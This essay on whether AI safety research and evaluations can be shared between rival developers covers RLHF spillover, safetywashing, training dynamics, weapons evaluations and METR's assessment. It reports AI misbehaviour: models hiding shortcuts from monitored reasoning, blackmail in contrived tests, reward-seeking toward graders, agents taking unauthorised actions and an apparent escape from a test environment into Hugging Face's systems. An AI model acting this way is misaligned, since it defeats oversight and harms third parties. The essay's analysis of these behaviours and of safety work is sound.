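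When ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard far enough behind drops out on its own. When they are worth more and the final prize matters a great deal, the bargain works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large. In one numerical example, the laggard must be exactly two discoveries behind. A laggard only one behind thinks it has a good chance of winning and prefers to race. If it is three or more behind, the leader is so likely to win that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself. If defeat is made less harmful to the loser, the bargain fails even at two discoveries, because the leader has less to fear from a race.

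Neither side needs perfect information about the other. Stafford and Trager looked at two cases in which only one side could hide anything. In the first, they found that a laggard that could do research in secret might still prefer the bargain if research was expensive or accidents were likely. In the second, a leader that could hide its discoveries could promise to share something at fixed intervals, although a run of bad luck might leave it with nothing new to share and end the deal.

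Their historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The first American and Soviet drafts dealt only with stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without the weapons, including several that could have built them within a decade, objected to giving something up for nothing, and won a promise of peaceful nuclear technology in return. The comparison is reasonable but loose, since many of those countries also had allies to protect them and might have stayed out of the race anyway. In AI, the technology shared under such a bargain could make it easier for the laggard to race later, which is the risk Fuhrmann saw in peaceful nuclear help.

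Safety knowledge might also fail to persuade the laggard to leave the race. In the model, the laggard does so in exchange for discoveries that make it richer or stronger, and an alignment technique might not be valuable enough to replace them. The leader's threat to stop sharing would also be less believable, because withholding safety methods would raise its own risk of suffering from the laggard's accidents. An agency could avoid these problems by sharing safety methods unconditionally and offering something else in exchange for restraint, such as access to AI services that run on the leader's machines.

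### A break-even calculation

An example with invented numbers shows how these effects combine. Suppose a rival laboratory has a 20 percent chance of losing control of a system over some period. A shared safety method would cut this to 12 percent if the laboratory changed nothing else. But the laboratory feels safer and develops faster, which brings the chance back to 15 percent. Capability spillover from the method adds 2 percentage points of misuse risk.

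Adding the risks gives a total of 17 percent, compared with 20 percent without sharing, so sharing reduces the danger by 3 points. More generally, sharing helps when

reduction in risk > risk compensation + capability spillover

which here means 8 > 3 + 2. With the other numbers unchanged, sharing stops paying when spillover exceeds 5 points. Adding the risks slightly overstates the total because both disasters could happen. If they are independent, the exact total is 16.7 percent and the break-even spillover is just under 6 points.

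Whether sharing helps depends on how much risk faster development adds back. If it brought the chance of losing control back up to 19 percent instead of 15, the total would be 21 percent and sharing would do harm, even though the method worked as promised. An agency that could persuade the recipient to keep to its old pace would reduce the total to 14 percent.

The method might also work less well for the recipient than for its inventors, since some of the skill in using it may be hard to write down. If it cut the risk by only 4 points but made the laboratory just as confident, the total would again be 21 percent. In that case, sending experts along with the method could keep sharing it from doing harm.

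The total also depends on who receives the method. The 2 points of spillover might be right for a single laboratory that keeps the method to itself. If the agency published the method and criminals learned from it too, the spillover could be 6 points. Publishing would then do harm, even though sending the method to the one laboratory would help.

The calculation gives equal weight to a point of misuse risk and a point of loss-of-control risk. But losing control might be ten times as bad as a wave of fraud, in which case a 5-point drop in loss-of-control risk would outweigh a rise of almost 50 points in the risk of fraud. If the misuse were an engineered pandemic, equal weight might well be right.

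None of the race models includes all of these effects. Most fix the number of competitors, so they cannot show a safety method helping a criminal group or a new company enter the race. They treat each state or company as one decision-maker, although a safety team and a sales department may want to use a new method differently. They also leave out the danger that every laboratory adopts the same method and it has an unnoticed flaw. Sharing would then make accidents less frequent but more likely to happen in several places at once.

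Most of the numbers an agency would need do not exist. Nobody has measured any laboratory's chance of losing control of a system, and the 75 percent in Gan's model is a judgment taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Researchers can measure how often a detector catches sabotage in a test, but they can't yet calculate how much that lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that decisiveness is hard to quantify, and enmity is probably no easier. The size of capability spillover is disputed even for well-known techniques.

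Risk compensation may be the easiest of these quantities to study, because developers' decisions about testing and release can be dated. A researcher with access to a company's records could check whether it shortened its tests, released models sooner or gave them wider permissions after adopting a new safety method. The researcher could then compare the company with competitors that had not yet adopted the method, since the whole industry might have been speeding up anyway.

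## Can alignment research be separated from research that makes AI more capable?

Alignment techniques make an AI system pursue what its developers intend, and customers mostly want the same thing. An assistant that misreads instructions, invents facts or gives up halfway through a task is both less safe and less useful, so fixing those faults also improves the product. If all alignment research works this way, no country can share it with a rival without making the rival's AI systems better. The history of reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best evidence for this view.

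### How human feedback made language models useful

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document but doesn't reliably answer questions. If someone types "What is the capital of France?", it might continue with "What is the capital of Spain?", because such questions often appear together in quizzes.

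Developers usually correct some of this by having people write good answers to sample requests and training the model to imitate them. The next step is human feedback, in which the model writes two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. Choosing is quicker than writing an answer, and people can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have written.

Once the developer has collected many of these choices, it trains a second model, called the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives each answer a score. If two answers have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

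1 / [1 + exp(*r*₂ − *r*₁)]

The predicted chance that a person chooses one option over another is 50 percent when the two have equal scores and 88 percent when the first leads by two points. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match people's choices as closely as possible.

Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually penalise the model for drifting too far from its starting point. The reward model only imitates human judgement, so a language model trained enough against it will produce answers that score well but people would dislike.

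This procedure trains a model to give the kind of answer that the people comparing answers prefer, whether that is a refusal to provide a recipe for poison or tidy code. Because the method isn't specific to safety, a laboratory that adopts it to stop its model from helping poisoners can also use it to improve the model's programming.

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons. They presented this as safety work because it let people convey a goal they could recognise but not write down as a formula. In 2022, OpenAI applied the method to its language model GPT-3. People preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of the original GPT-3, even when the original was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released later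 that year, used nearly the same method.

Companies now use alignment training to give their products a personality. The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes how Anthropic trained Claude on written principles, some from the UN's declaration of human rights and others from Apple's terms of service. With Claude 3, Anthropic added a separate "character training" stage, in which researchers closely check how each trait changes the model's behaviour. A competitor that learned how to run this stage could use it to make a model more honest, or simply more pleasant to talk to.

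Bucknall and colleagues name human feedback as a safety technique with "capability externalities". They also note that a safety advance can make a system more suitable for release. However clever an AI agent is, a bank won't let it make payments if it occasionally invents account numbers. A method that stops this would make the agent much more valuable without teaching it anything new about banking.

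The spillover from an alignment technique can therefore be very large, but publishing this one was not necessarily a mistake. Companies badly wanted models that followed instructions and would probably have found another way to get them, perhaps one less suited to teaching a model when to refuse. Every leading developer now uses some form of the method, so explaining the basic idea to a rival today reveals almost nothing.

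### Safety tests that mostly measure ability

Researchers who try to measure safety alone often end up measuring capability as well. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how often this happened. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting an improvement in capability as progress on safety.

The researchers started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including school mathematics and medical questions. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others. Each model's capability score was its value on this combination.

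Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. For comparison, the tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average.

Scores on several well-known safety tests correlated with capability even more strongly than that. The figure was 78.7 percent for MT-Bench, which scores how well a model's conversation suits human preferences. It was 81.2 percent for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, and 82.2 percent for a test of everyday moral knowledge. A company could raise all three scores just by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests had this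 problem.

Results on other tests were very different. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, had a correlation of −66.8 percent, so more capable models flattered more. More capable models also tended to be somewhat worse at resisting jailbreaks, with correlations between −28 and −43 percent. Knowledge useful for biological, chemical or computer attacks grew strongly with capability.

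The formula used to score a test can determine whether it measures safety or ability. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of this, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Suppose one model states 60 percent confidence in every answer and is right 60 percent of the time, while another states 90 percent and is right 90 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, only because it answers more questions correctly. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for a formula that isolates calibration error.

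These correlations compare finished models with one another, so they don't measure capability spillover. The study didn't test what a recipient could do with a shared safety method. Larger models do better on TruthfulQA because they know more facts, but a method that raises a model's TruthfulQA score won't necessarily make it better at chemistry. And a method that stops models from flattering users might still reveal a valuable training technique, even though flattery gets worse as models improve. To measure spillover directly, researchers would have to test a model's general ability before and after applying a safety method, and also see what other developers could build with that method.

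The correlations help show where sharing is most useful. A rival that builds bigger models will probably get better TruthfulQA scores without help, but making the models bigger won't fix their flattery or jailbreak problems. Ren and colleagues similarly advise safety researchers to concentrate on faults that persist as models grow. They also found that verbal arguments were a poor guide to which areas of research were distinct from capability. For example, two kinds of test both measured resistance to trick inputs, but one had a correlation of 81.5 percent with capability and the other had a negative correlation. An agency should therefore be wary of approving a method for release just because its inventors call it safety research. It could also ask them for test results on the model's general ability.

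Later research gives reason to be careful with the exact figures. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, reports that one safety measure had a correlation of 0.85 with a test of general knowledge across the first nine models, but only 0.16 across 20. Two safety measures seemed to conflict across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. On one test, five models scored below a hypothetical model that always gave the same verdict. Ren and colleagues used more models than the audit did, but those models were from 2024, and the pattern may have changed since.

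Testing a model's behaviour also provides only limited information. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which people might judge less safe than GPT-2 because it could help design a weapon. GPT-2, a model from 2019, is too weak to do so however badly it behaves. A single training run can both improve a model's behaviour and increase the harm it could do.

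### Warnings about what fails

Research into what goes wrong in training is much easier to separate from capability work. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. If a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model might keep taking just as many shortcuts but stop mentioning them.

The developer would find fewer shortcuts in the reasoning and might think the training had worked, when it had only made the reasoning a worse guide to what the model was doing. If the developer later discovered this, it could warn other laboratories not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

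A rival that read this warning could avoid the same mistake and keep a useful way of monitoring its models. It would also gain a little beyond safety, because it could use the computing power for something other than a failed experiment. The most worrying reader would be a company that wanted to hide its model's misbehaviour from outside inspectors, since the warning describes a way to make the model's written reasoning less revealing. Doing this would also make the company's own monitoring worse. But the warning wouldn't teach anyone how to make a model better at difficult tasks.

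In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, published in June 2026, Google DeepMind researchers Engels and Nanda (2026) studied training in which one model learns from sample answers written by another, the teacher. When the new model picked up a bad habit, deleting the samples that showed it, which is the obvious remedy, often worked surprisingly poorly.

Engels and Nanda studied three habits that a version of Gemini had picked up from training on a teacher model's answers: expressing negative emotions, getting confused about the date, and resorting to blackmail in a highly contrived test. The last two came largely from the teacher. For some small sets of requests, using a different teacher's answers removed the habit, but deleting the requests did not. Engels and Nanda discuss seven possible explanations but still don't know which features of the training samples pass on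 the habits.

A rival could also learn from this work that once a teacher model has a behaviour, developers can pass it on to later models fairly easily. This might apply to useful skills as well as honesty. But any company that trains its models by distillation already relies on this transfer. For such a company, the more important lesson is that its models may be inheriting faults that it cannot remove by cleaning the data.

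Companies have a commercial reason to keep failures secret, since a competitor that doesn't know about them may waste months repeating them. But when the failure makes a model harder to monitor, the competitor may not notice anything has gone wrong and could release the model.

### Research on how training shapes behaviour

Some research is hard to classify because it helps developers understand training in general. One example is Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), in which Teun van der Weij and colleagues study why some traits, such as flattery, taking shortcuts or trying to please whoever grades the work, become more common in a model during reinforcement learning. They developed a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures behind such changes. They want developers to be able to remove the pressure that produces a bad trait instead of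 suppressing the trait afterwards.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses related mathematics, the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Each possible answer has a score *s* for how strongly it shows a trait, and one step of training multiplies the answer's probability by a factor *ω*. If the scores stay fixed, the average level of the trait changes by

Cov(*ω*, *s*)

This is the covariance of the two quantities. It is positive when the answers that show the trait also tend to be the ones that training makes more likely.

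Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a model's answers are correct and half of them flatter the user. Flattery is a little more common among the correct answers, so 30 percent of all answers are correct and flattering, 20 percent are correct and plain, 20 percent are wrong and flattering, and 30 percent are wrong and plain. The developer rewards only correctness. One step of training multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.2 and of every wrong answer by 0.8. The share of flattering answers becomes

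0.30 × 1.2 + 0.20 × 0.8 = 0.52

Flattery has risen from 50 to 52 percent, although nobody rewarded it, because it happened to accompany correct answers. A developer who knew this could stop the rise by adding exercises in which the correct answers are the ones without flattery.

The same equation describes the growth of useful traits. In the example, correct answers rose from 50 to 60 percent in the same step. A laboratory that could predict which exercises spread flattery could probably also predict which ones spread persistence or careful checking, and choose its exercises accordingly.

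Van der Weij and colleagues predict that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. A habit of working out what the grader wants can help in every exercise, while a trick for winning one game helps only in that game. *Physics of RL* explores the same idea in a simplified mathematical model, in which reward-seeking takes over if the training is varied enough, even when it is very rare at the start. Each tenfold drop in the starting rate multiplies the variety required by about the same factor.

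Developers could read this prediction as a warning that varied training may produce models that prioritize scoring well over doing the task well. They could also read it as advice to vary training, because general problem-solving skills should spread to new tasks for much the same reason. The advice is probably less useful to them than the warning, since most developers already know that variety helps a model handle unfamiliar tasks.

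The evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, reported in July 2026 that versions of OpenAI's o3 from later in training sided more often with what they believed their grader wanted. The pseudonymous researcher vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. This single attempt on a different model gives reason to doubt that the effect is universal, but it doesn't refute the result for o3.

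This check was possible because Olmo's developers had published versions of the model from before and after the relevant training. Those versions are far more useful to a competitor than an equation, so a laboratory that wants outsiders to test its theory of training may have to share things much more valuable than the theory.

Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic helped develop the framework, which suggests that the two competitors saw little commercial danger in publishing it. An agency could reasonably share the equations and the prediction about varied training. It should be more careful with a laboratory's measurements of its own training runs, because a rival could learn from them which exercises improved which skills.

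### Comparing areas of cooperation

Bucknall and colleagues rated their four areas of safety work on each of the four risks of cooperating with a rival.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
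| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification means checking a claim already made. An inspector might confirm that a developer trained a model on a particular dataset, rather than find out what data the developer used. The parties can therefore agree in advance on what the inspector will learn. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. A dishonest partner could still hide a flaw in a jointly built verification system and use it to fake compliance. Publishing the code and paying people to find flaws would reduce that risk.

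Writing protocols does not require access to a model. The main danger is political, because governments sometimes use international standards to favour their own companies.

Infrastructure includes shared computers and software. A partner could use computers bought for safety experiments to train a more powerful model, although this would be harder to hide on a machine its rivals also use. Cooperation on evaluations can expose methods for eliciting a model's capabilities or specialist knowledge about weapons, so the risk depends heavily on what the partners test.

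These ratings are judgements, not measurements. Bucknall and colleagues don't claim to have found the best areas for cooperation, and they leave the benefits of each area to future research. This gap matters for protocols, which are low-risk partly because people learn little from writing them. A careless developer might learn little from them too. The differences between areas are also small, since none was rated worse than moderate.

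Alignment techniques are not one of the four areas, so an agency can't use the ranking to decide whether to share them. It could still ask the same four questions about a particular technique. For human feedback, the risks of sabotage and of exposing other secrets would have been low, but the risk of advancing AI everywhere turned out to be high. Few reviewers would have foreseen ChatGPT in 2017, when the main demonstration was a robot doing a backflip. An agency would sometimes underestimate the risk of advancing AI in the same way.

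### From warnings to full recipes

Alignment research varies so much that one rule for all of it would work badly. An agency could instead rank each piece by how much it would help a recipient build a more capable model.

Warnings and negative results would do the least to make AI more capable. Engels and Nanda's account of failed filters, for example, saves other developers some wasted effort but offers little help in building a more capable model. An agency should normally send such findings quickly to every serious developer, though it might delay a finding that also describes an attack that still works.

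The next category is tools that examine a model without changing it. The FAR.AI lie detector can show a developer that its model is hiding something, but the developer still has to work out how to fix the problem. The main risk is that someone will train a model to evade the tool, so the agency might keep some versions secret for inspectors to use.

General explanations of training, such as the framework by van der Weij and colleagues, could help a rival somewhat more, because an equation that predicts which traits will spread applies to skills as well as faults. The rival would still need computing power and experienced staff to run its own experiments and learn which exercises to use.

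A description of a successful training method is more useful still, even without the data. OpenAI reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning on realistic situations could make a model more truthful and more willing to accept correction, and that the improvement carried over to many other tests of alignment. It did not reveal the details of its training data or exercises. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) created their own data and exercises and reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight OpenAI model. The training also made the model harder to corrupt with requests to play a bad character.

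The results were much weaker on other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their artificial data weren't good enough for these models, and that newer models had less room to improve. If they are right about the data, OpenAI's secrecy protected some of its training knowledge but also made a safety method less useful to others. An agency that wanted a careless laboratory to make the method work might have to supply more than a description of it.

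Sharing a full training recipe, including the data, exercises, reward model, settings and code, would reveal the most. It would spare the recipient much of the trial and error they would face with only a written description. But the recipient could also replace the honesty exercises with programming exercises and use the rest of the recipe to build a more capable model.

A method can rank much lower on this list if recipients already know how it works. Human feedback would have ranked near the top before 2022, but its basic recipe is now common knowledge. For newer methods, an agency could ask the developer to share only part of the recipe. The developer could share the examples that teach a model to be honest and withhold the software that trains on them, because the examples are more specific to safety. A laboratory with its own working training system could use the examples immediately,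 while one without such a system would get little help in building a more powerful model.

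## Can evaluation methods be shared without spreading dangerous knowledge?

With evaluations, unlike training methods, it often makes more sense to share the software and withhold the examples. The software that runs a test is mostly harmless, but the questions may help someone build a weapon, and publishing them can also ruin the test.

### The parts of an evaluation

The AI Security Institute gave Mythos Preview hacking exercises called capture-the-flag, in which the model must retrieve a hidden item, the flag. The test question is a computer with a deliberate weakness. Software connects the model to it, records each step and keeps the model off the real internet. Scoring is simple because the model either produces the flag or doesn't. To get the model's best performance, the tester gives it tools, clear instructions and many attempts. The result is a success rate, and it takes expert knowledge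 to judge whether that rate would matter in a real attack.

| Part | What a recipient could do for safety | What else a recipient could do |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Run the same tests and compare results | Measure progress in any skill, including harmful ones |
| Questions | Repeat the test on another model | Learn from hazardous content, or train a model on the answers |
| Scoring | Check that two results mean the same thing | Read the marking guide as instructions, or train a model to raise its score |
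| Elicitation methods | Avoid underestimating a model | Get better work out of a model for any purpose |
| Results | Repair safeguards and warn defenders | Choose the model most useful for an attack |
| Expert knowledge | Decide which tests matter | Learn which routes to serious harm experts find most realistic |

For a question about weapons, the grading guide can be more sensitive than the question itself because it nearly gives the answer. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) explained in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) that it often has a language model grade open-ended answers using a guide that lists what a correct answer must contain.

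The expert knowledge may be the most sensitive part. Before writing a test, the institute works out how an AI system could lead to real harm. This often requires secret information about particular attackers and their methods. An attacker who obtained that analysis could skip much of the planning.

### Sharing the software

UK AISI publicly released its testing software, Inspect, in May 2024. By June 2026, it included more than 200 ready-made evaluations drawn from public tests, and more than 240 people had contributed to its code, according to the institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. Apollo Research abandoned its own system after trying Inspect for three months. The playbook also gives advice on other testing infrastructure, such as how to run untrusted code and host the largest open-weight models.

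Bucknall and colleagues think cooperation on this kind of software probably avoids the main risks of sharing evaluation methods. The software contains no knowledge of weapons, and a laboratory that can train a dangerous model already has some way of testing it. A new safety institute in a small country gains much more than such a laboratory, because it would otherwise have to build everything from scratch.

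The institute's own problems are another reason to share advice on containment. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists an April 2026 experiment in which an AI agent in an isolated test environment identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators. Later that year, agents in a routine hacking test took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Anyone who received a hacking test without good advice on containment could cause the kind of harm the test was meant to measure.

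### When better testing means better performance

Bucknall and colleagues note that some developers now include "think step by step" in their reasoning models' standing instructions. A method that testers use therefore also improves the product. Other elicitation methods take more work. UK AISI adjusts a model's settings, gives it extra training on the subject of the test, gets around its safeguards, and builds scaffolding, which is software that gives a model tools or queries it repeatedly. Scaffolding that helps a model finish a hacking exercise may also help it with an ordinary programming job.

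The argument for sharing these methods is that a tester who is bad at eliciting a model's abilities will declare a dangerous model safe. Even a setting as routine as the computing limit can affect the results. In 2026, UK AISI found that letting agents use more computing power changed both their measured ability and how fast the best models seemed to be improving. Two governments could therefore test the same model with different computing limits and disagree about whether it was dangerous.

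In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, sorts the parts of a biological evaluation into those for the public, those for trusted experts and those for the few people who need them. Many of the experts it consulted wanted developers to publish their elicitation methods, but others objected, so the forum reserved the details for trusted experts. It suggested that developers could still publish general principles and the number of hours they had spent on elicitation.

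Governments already publish general advice on evaluation. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an international network of government AI institutes completed its first guide for outside evaluators, which covers elicitation. Publication seems right for methods that any competent developer knows. A finished scaffold for a dangerous subject should be shared more carefully, because the recipient could use it immediately. UK AISI acknowledges that evaluators may create systems riskier than the ones they received. A model that testers have specially trained for a dangerous subject, or stripped of its safeguards, needs the same protection as any other dangerous model.

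### Asking about weapons without teaching about them

Ideally, evaluators would test directly whether a model knows how to make a weapon, but the questions and answers would then be a manual. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this in *The WMDP Benchmark* by using proxy questions. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. They cover knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, is closely related to it or is one component of it. A model that knows little about these subjects probably can't help much with making a weapon.

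At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality. Li and colleagues also asked specialists to flag anything sensitive and immediately removed whatever they flagged. Two further experts then reviewed each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers checked the collection against American export controls.

The screening removed 122 biology questions, which the team kept as a private test. Two models scored about equally well on the public and private questions, both before and after training to remove hazardous knowledge. This suggests the public questions are a good proxy for the private ones, but both models were small by today's standards, and the check covered only biology. A high score is hard to interpret, since a model may answer every question correctly and still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

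Researchers still use the benchmark. *ICCU* (2026), a study of how to make models withhold dangerous knowledge, used a version with 3,668 questions. If Li and colleagues had kept everything private, outsiders could not have compared such methods on the same test.

### Giving developers a target

Even a test with no hazardous content can help someone build a dangerous model by showing them whether they are making progress. Bucknall and colleagues raise this concern about precise tests of dangerous abilities. If the scoring is automated, the developer can also use the test for reinforcement learning. For example, a large collection of capture-the-flag exercises can be used to train a model to hack.

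Some improvements to a test also make it more useful for training a model in the dangerous ability it measures. UK AISI wants tests that give partial credit for incomplete solutions, so that it can detect signs of a dangerous ability before a model fully develops it. Partial credit also makes training easier, because a model that never solves the whole task would otherwise get no reward to learn from.

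The risk of sharing a test depends on whether the developer receiving it could write an equally good one without help. For ordinary hacking it probably could, since universities and hobbyists have published exercises for years. A test that took rare expertise in pathogens to write would be harder to reproduce, so the case for restricting it is stronger, even if no single question is dangerous.

Developers can also aim for a lower score. Li and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, a small model, to forget what WMDP tests. Its score on the biology questions fell from 65.5 to 29.3 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, while its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5 to 57 percent. The method was imprecise, because the model also forgot much introductory virology and computer security. But the public questions let researchers measure how well the safeguard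 worked, which is necessary for improving it. On tests of honesty or resistance to fraud, competition among developers for the best score could do some good, provided they don't simply train on the answers.

### Questions that leak into training data

A published test can end up in a model's training data by accident, because developers take much of it from the internet. Suppose a model can answer 60 percent of a certain kind of question without having seen them before, but has memorised the answers to half of a published test. It gets all of that half right and 60 percent of the rest, for a score of 80 percent. On a test of dangerous knowledge, the inflated score makes the model look more dangerous than it is. The mistake is worse on a test of safe behaviour, because the model looks safer than it is.

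Canada's AI Safety Institute favours openness by default in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's industry department, ISED. It recommends that evaluators publish their purpose, method, settings and margins of error, but withhold some questions. A model that does much better on the published questions than on the withheld ones has probably seen the published ones. UK AISI used this check in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024). Models did about as well on its private hacking exercises as on public ones, so leaked solutions were unlikely to explain their scores.

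Withholding a handful of questions isn't enough. In the Canadian institute's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly could plausibly score anywhere from 74 to 89 percent on similar questions. For a model that answers 12 of 20 withheld questions correctly, the same kind of calculation gives a range of about 39 to 78 percent, which is too wide to detect anything but severe leakage. Developers can also generate imitations of the published questions and train on those. The institute concludes that evaluators must withhold a large proportion of a test to reduce the problem substantially.

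This is a problem for an agency that shares tests only with trustworthy laboratories. Such a laboratory won't use the questions to build a weapon, but its own models are the ones being tested. Even if the agency doesn't share the questions, running the test can reveal them, because a developer that hosts its own model can record everything the tester types. UK AISI has asked companies to guarantee that they won't do this, and it tries not to reveal its full method to them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly. Bucknall and colleagues mention early experiments with secure environments that keep the test data private, which would help if both sides trusted the environment.

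### Joint tests by governments

The international network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya, but not China. Its third joint exercise, in July 2025, avoided most secrets by using public tests and publishing the results without naming the models. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that Singapore led tests in nine languages of whether AI agents would assist with fraud or leak sensitive information, and the UK led tests of hacking ability.

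The participants were mainly interested in what could make a test misleading. In the first part, two language models graded the agents' behaviour, and their grades differed from those of human reviewers about 23 and 28 percent of the time. For most languages, the models' grading was too lenient. In the hacking tests, between 13 and 40 percent of the tasks that agents failed involved technical faults in the test computers, so the scores may have understated the agents' ability. Evaluators anywhere could use these findings, which would teach an attacker almost nothing about hacking.

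The exercise is weaker evidence about sensitive tests, because nobody had to share secret questions. The UK and US institutes went further in July 2026, when they jointly assessed the hacking ability of the Chinese model Kimi K3, but those two governments have shared secrets for decades.

### Checking answers without revealing the secret

The United States government has extensive knowledge of nuclear weapons that it can't share with an AI company. In 2024 its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, began testing whether Anthropic's models would reveal dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic did not publish the findings of the first tests (Axios, *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, 2024).

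The two then developed a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones. After a year of testing in a secure environment, NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that it could share with Anthropic's staff, and Anthropic built the classifier from that list. Anthropic couldn't give the government its customers' conversations, so it wrote artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA checked the classifier's labels for these conversations, and Anthropic made corrections and tried again.

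In this arrangement the government keeps its secrets and only grades the company's work. This resembles the "negative guidance" that American officials gave French weapons scientists in the 1970s. It has the same weakness, because a hostile company could learn something by submitting enough carefully chosen examples. NNSA could limit this by restricting the number of grading rounds.

The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the worrying conversations in the test and raised no false alarms, and 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. Those figures imply that nearly three quarters of the test conversations were worrying, which leaves only about 80 harmless ones if there were 300 in all. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of 3 percent could label all 80 correctly, yet it would raise 30,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects. The classifier wrongly flagged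 some discussions of news from the Middle East when Anthropic tried it on real users. A second system that reviewed flagged conversations together recognised them as harmless.

Anthropic said in August 2025 that it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could copy it. A developer in a rival country would find this difficult because it would need its own government's weapons experts to write the list and mark the answers. An agency could describe the procedure to every country with such experts without collecting anyone's nuclear secrets.

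### METR's pilot with four developers

An outside evaluator can also examine a company's secrets and publish only its conclusions. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger of a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission.

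Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their unedited written reasoning. The companies also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. METR combined the evidence in a public report. All four companies saw a draft a week before publication, but none had the right to approve the report.

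METR concluded that internal agents at four competing AI companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against attempts to stop it. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. Outsiders could not have reached this judgement using only public models. All four companies let METR publish it, though none would have let the other three examine its unreleased models.

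Readers still have to take a good deal on trust. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, and it left out some interesting supporting details without saying where. It also admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It seldom contested redactions, and it dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the report is little help to an agency that wants to know which developer most needs assistance.

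The most serious weakness is that any company could withdraw without METR telling the public. Companies with poor safeguards had the most reason to leave, so the published results could be too favourable, and readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew. METR could fix this in its next round, tentatively planned for late 2026, by announcing at the start how many companies had joined. It could also repeat what it did when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report (METR, 2025), which was to read the versions with and without redactions and comment publicly on what the company had removed.

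## Who should see the data when an AI system causes an incident?

In July 2026, two months after METR published its risk report, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face needed to know what the agents had touched so it could repair the damage. Other developers wanted to know whether their own agents might do the same, and state officials wanted to know whether anyone had broken the law. OpenAI held most of the evidence and could largely decide how much each of them got.

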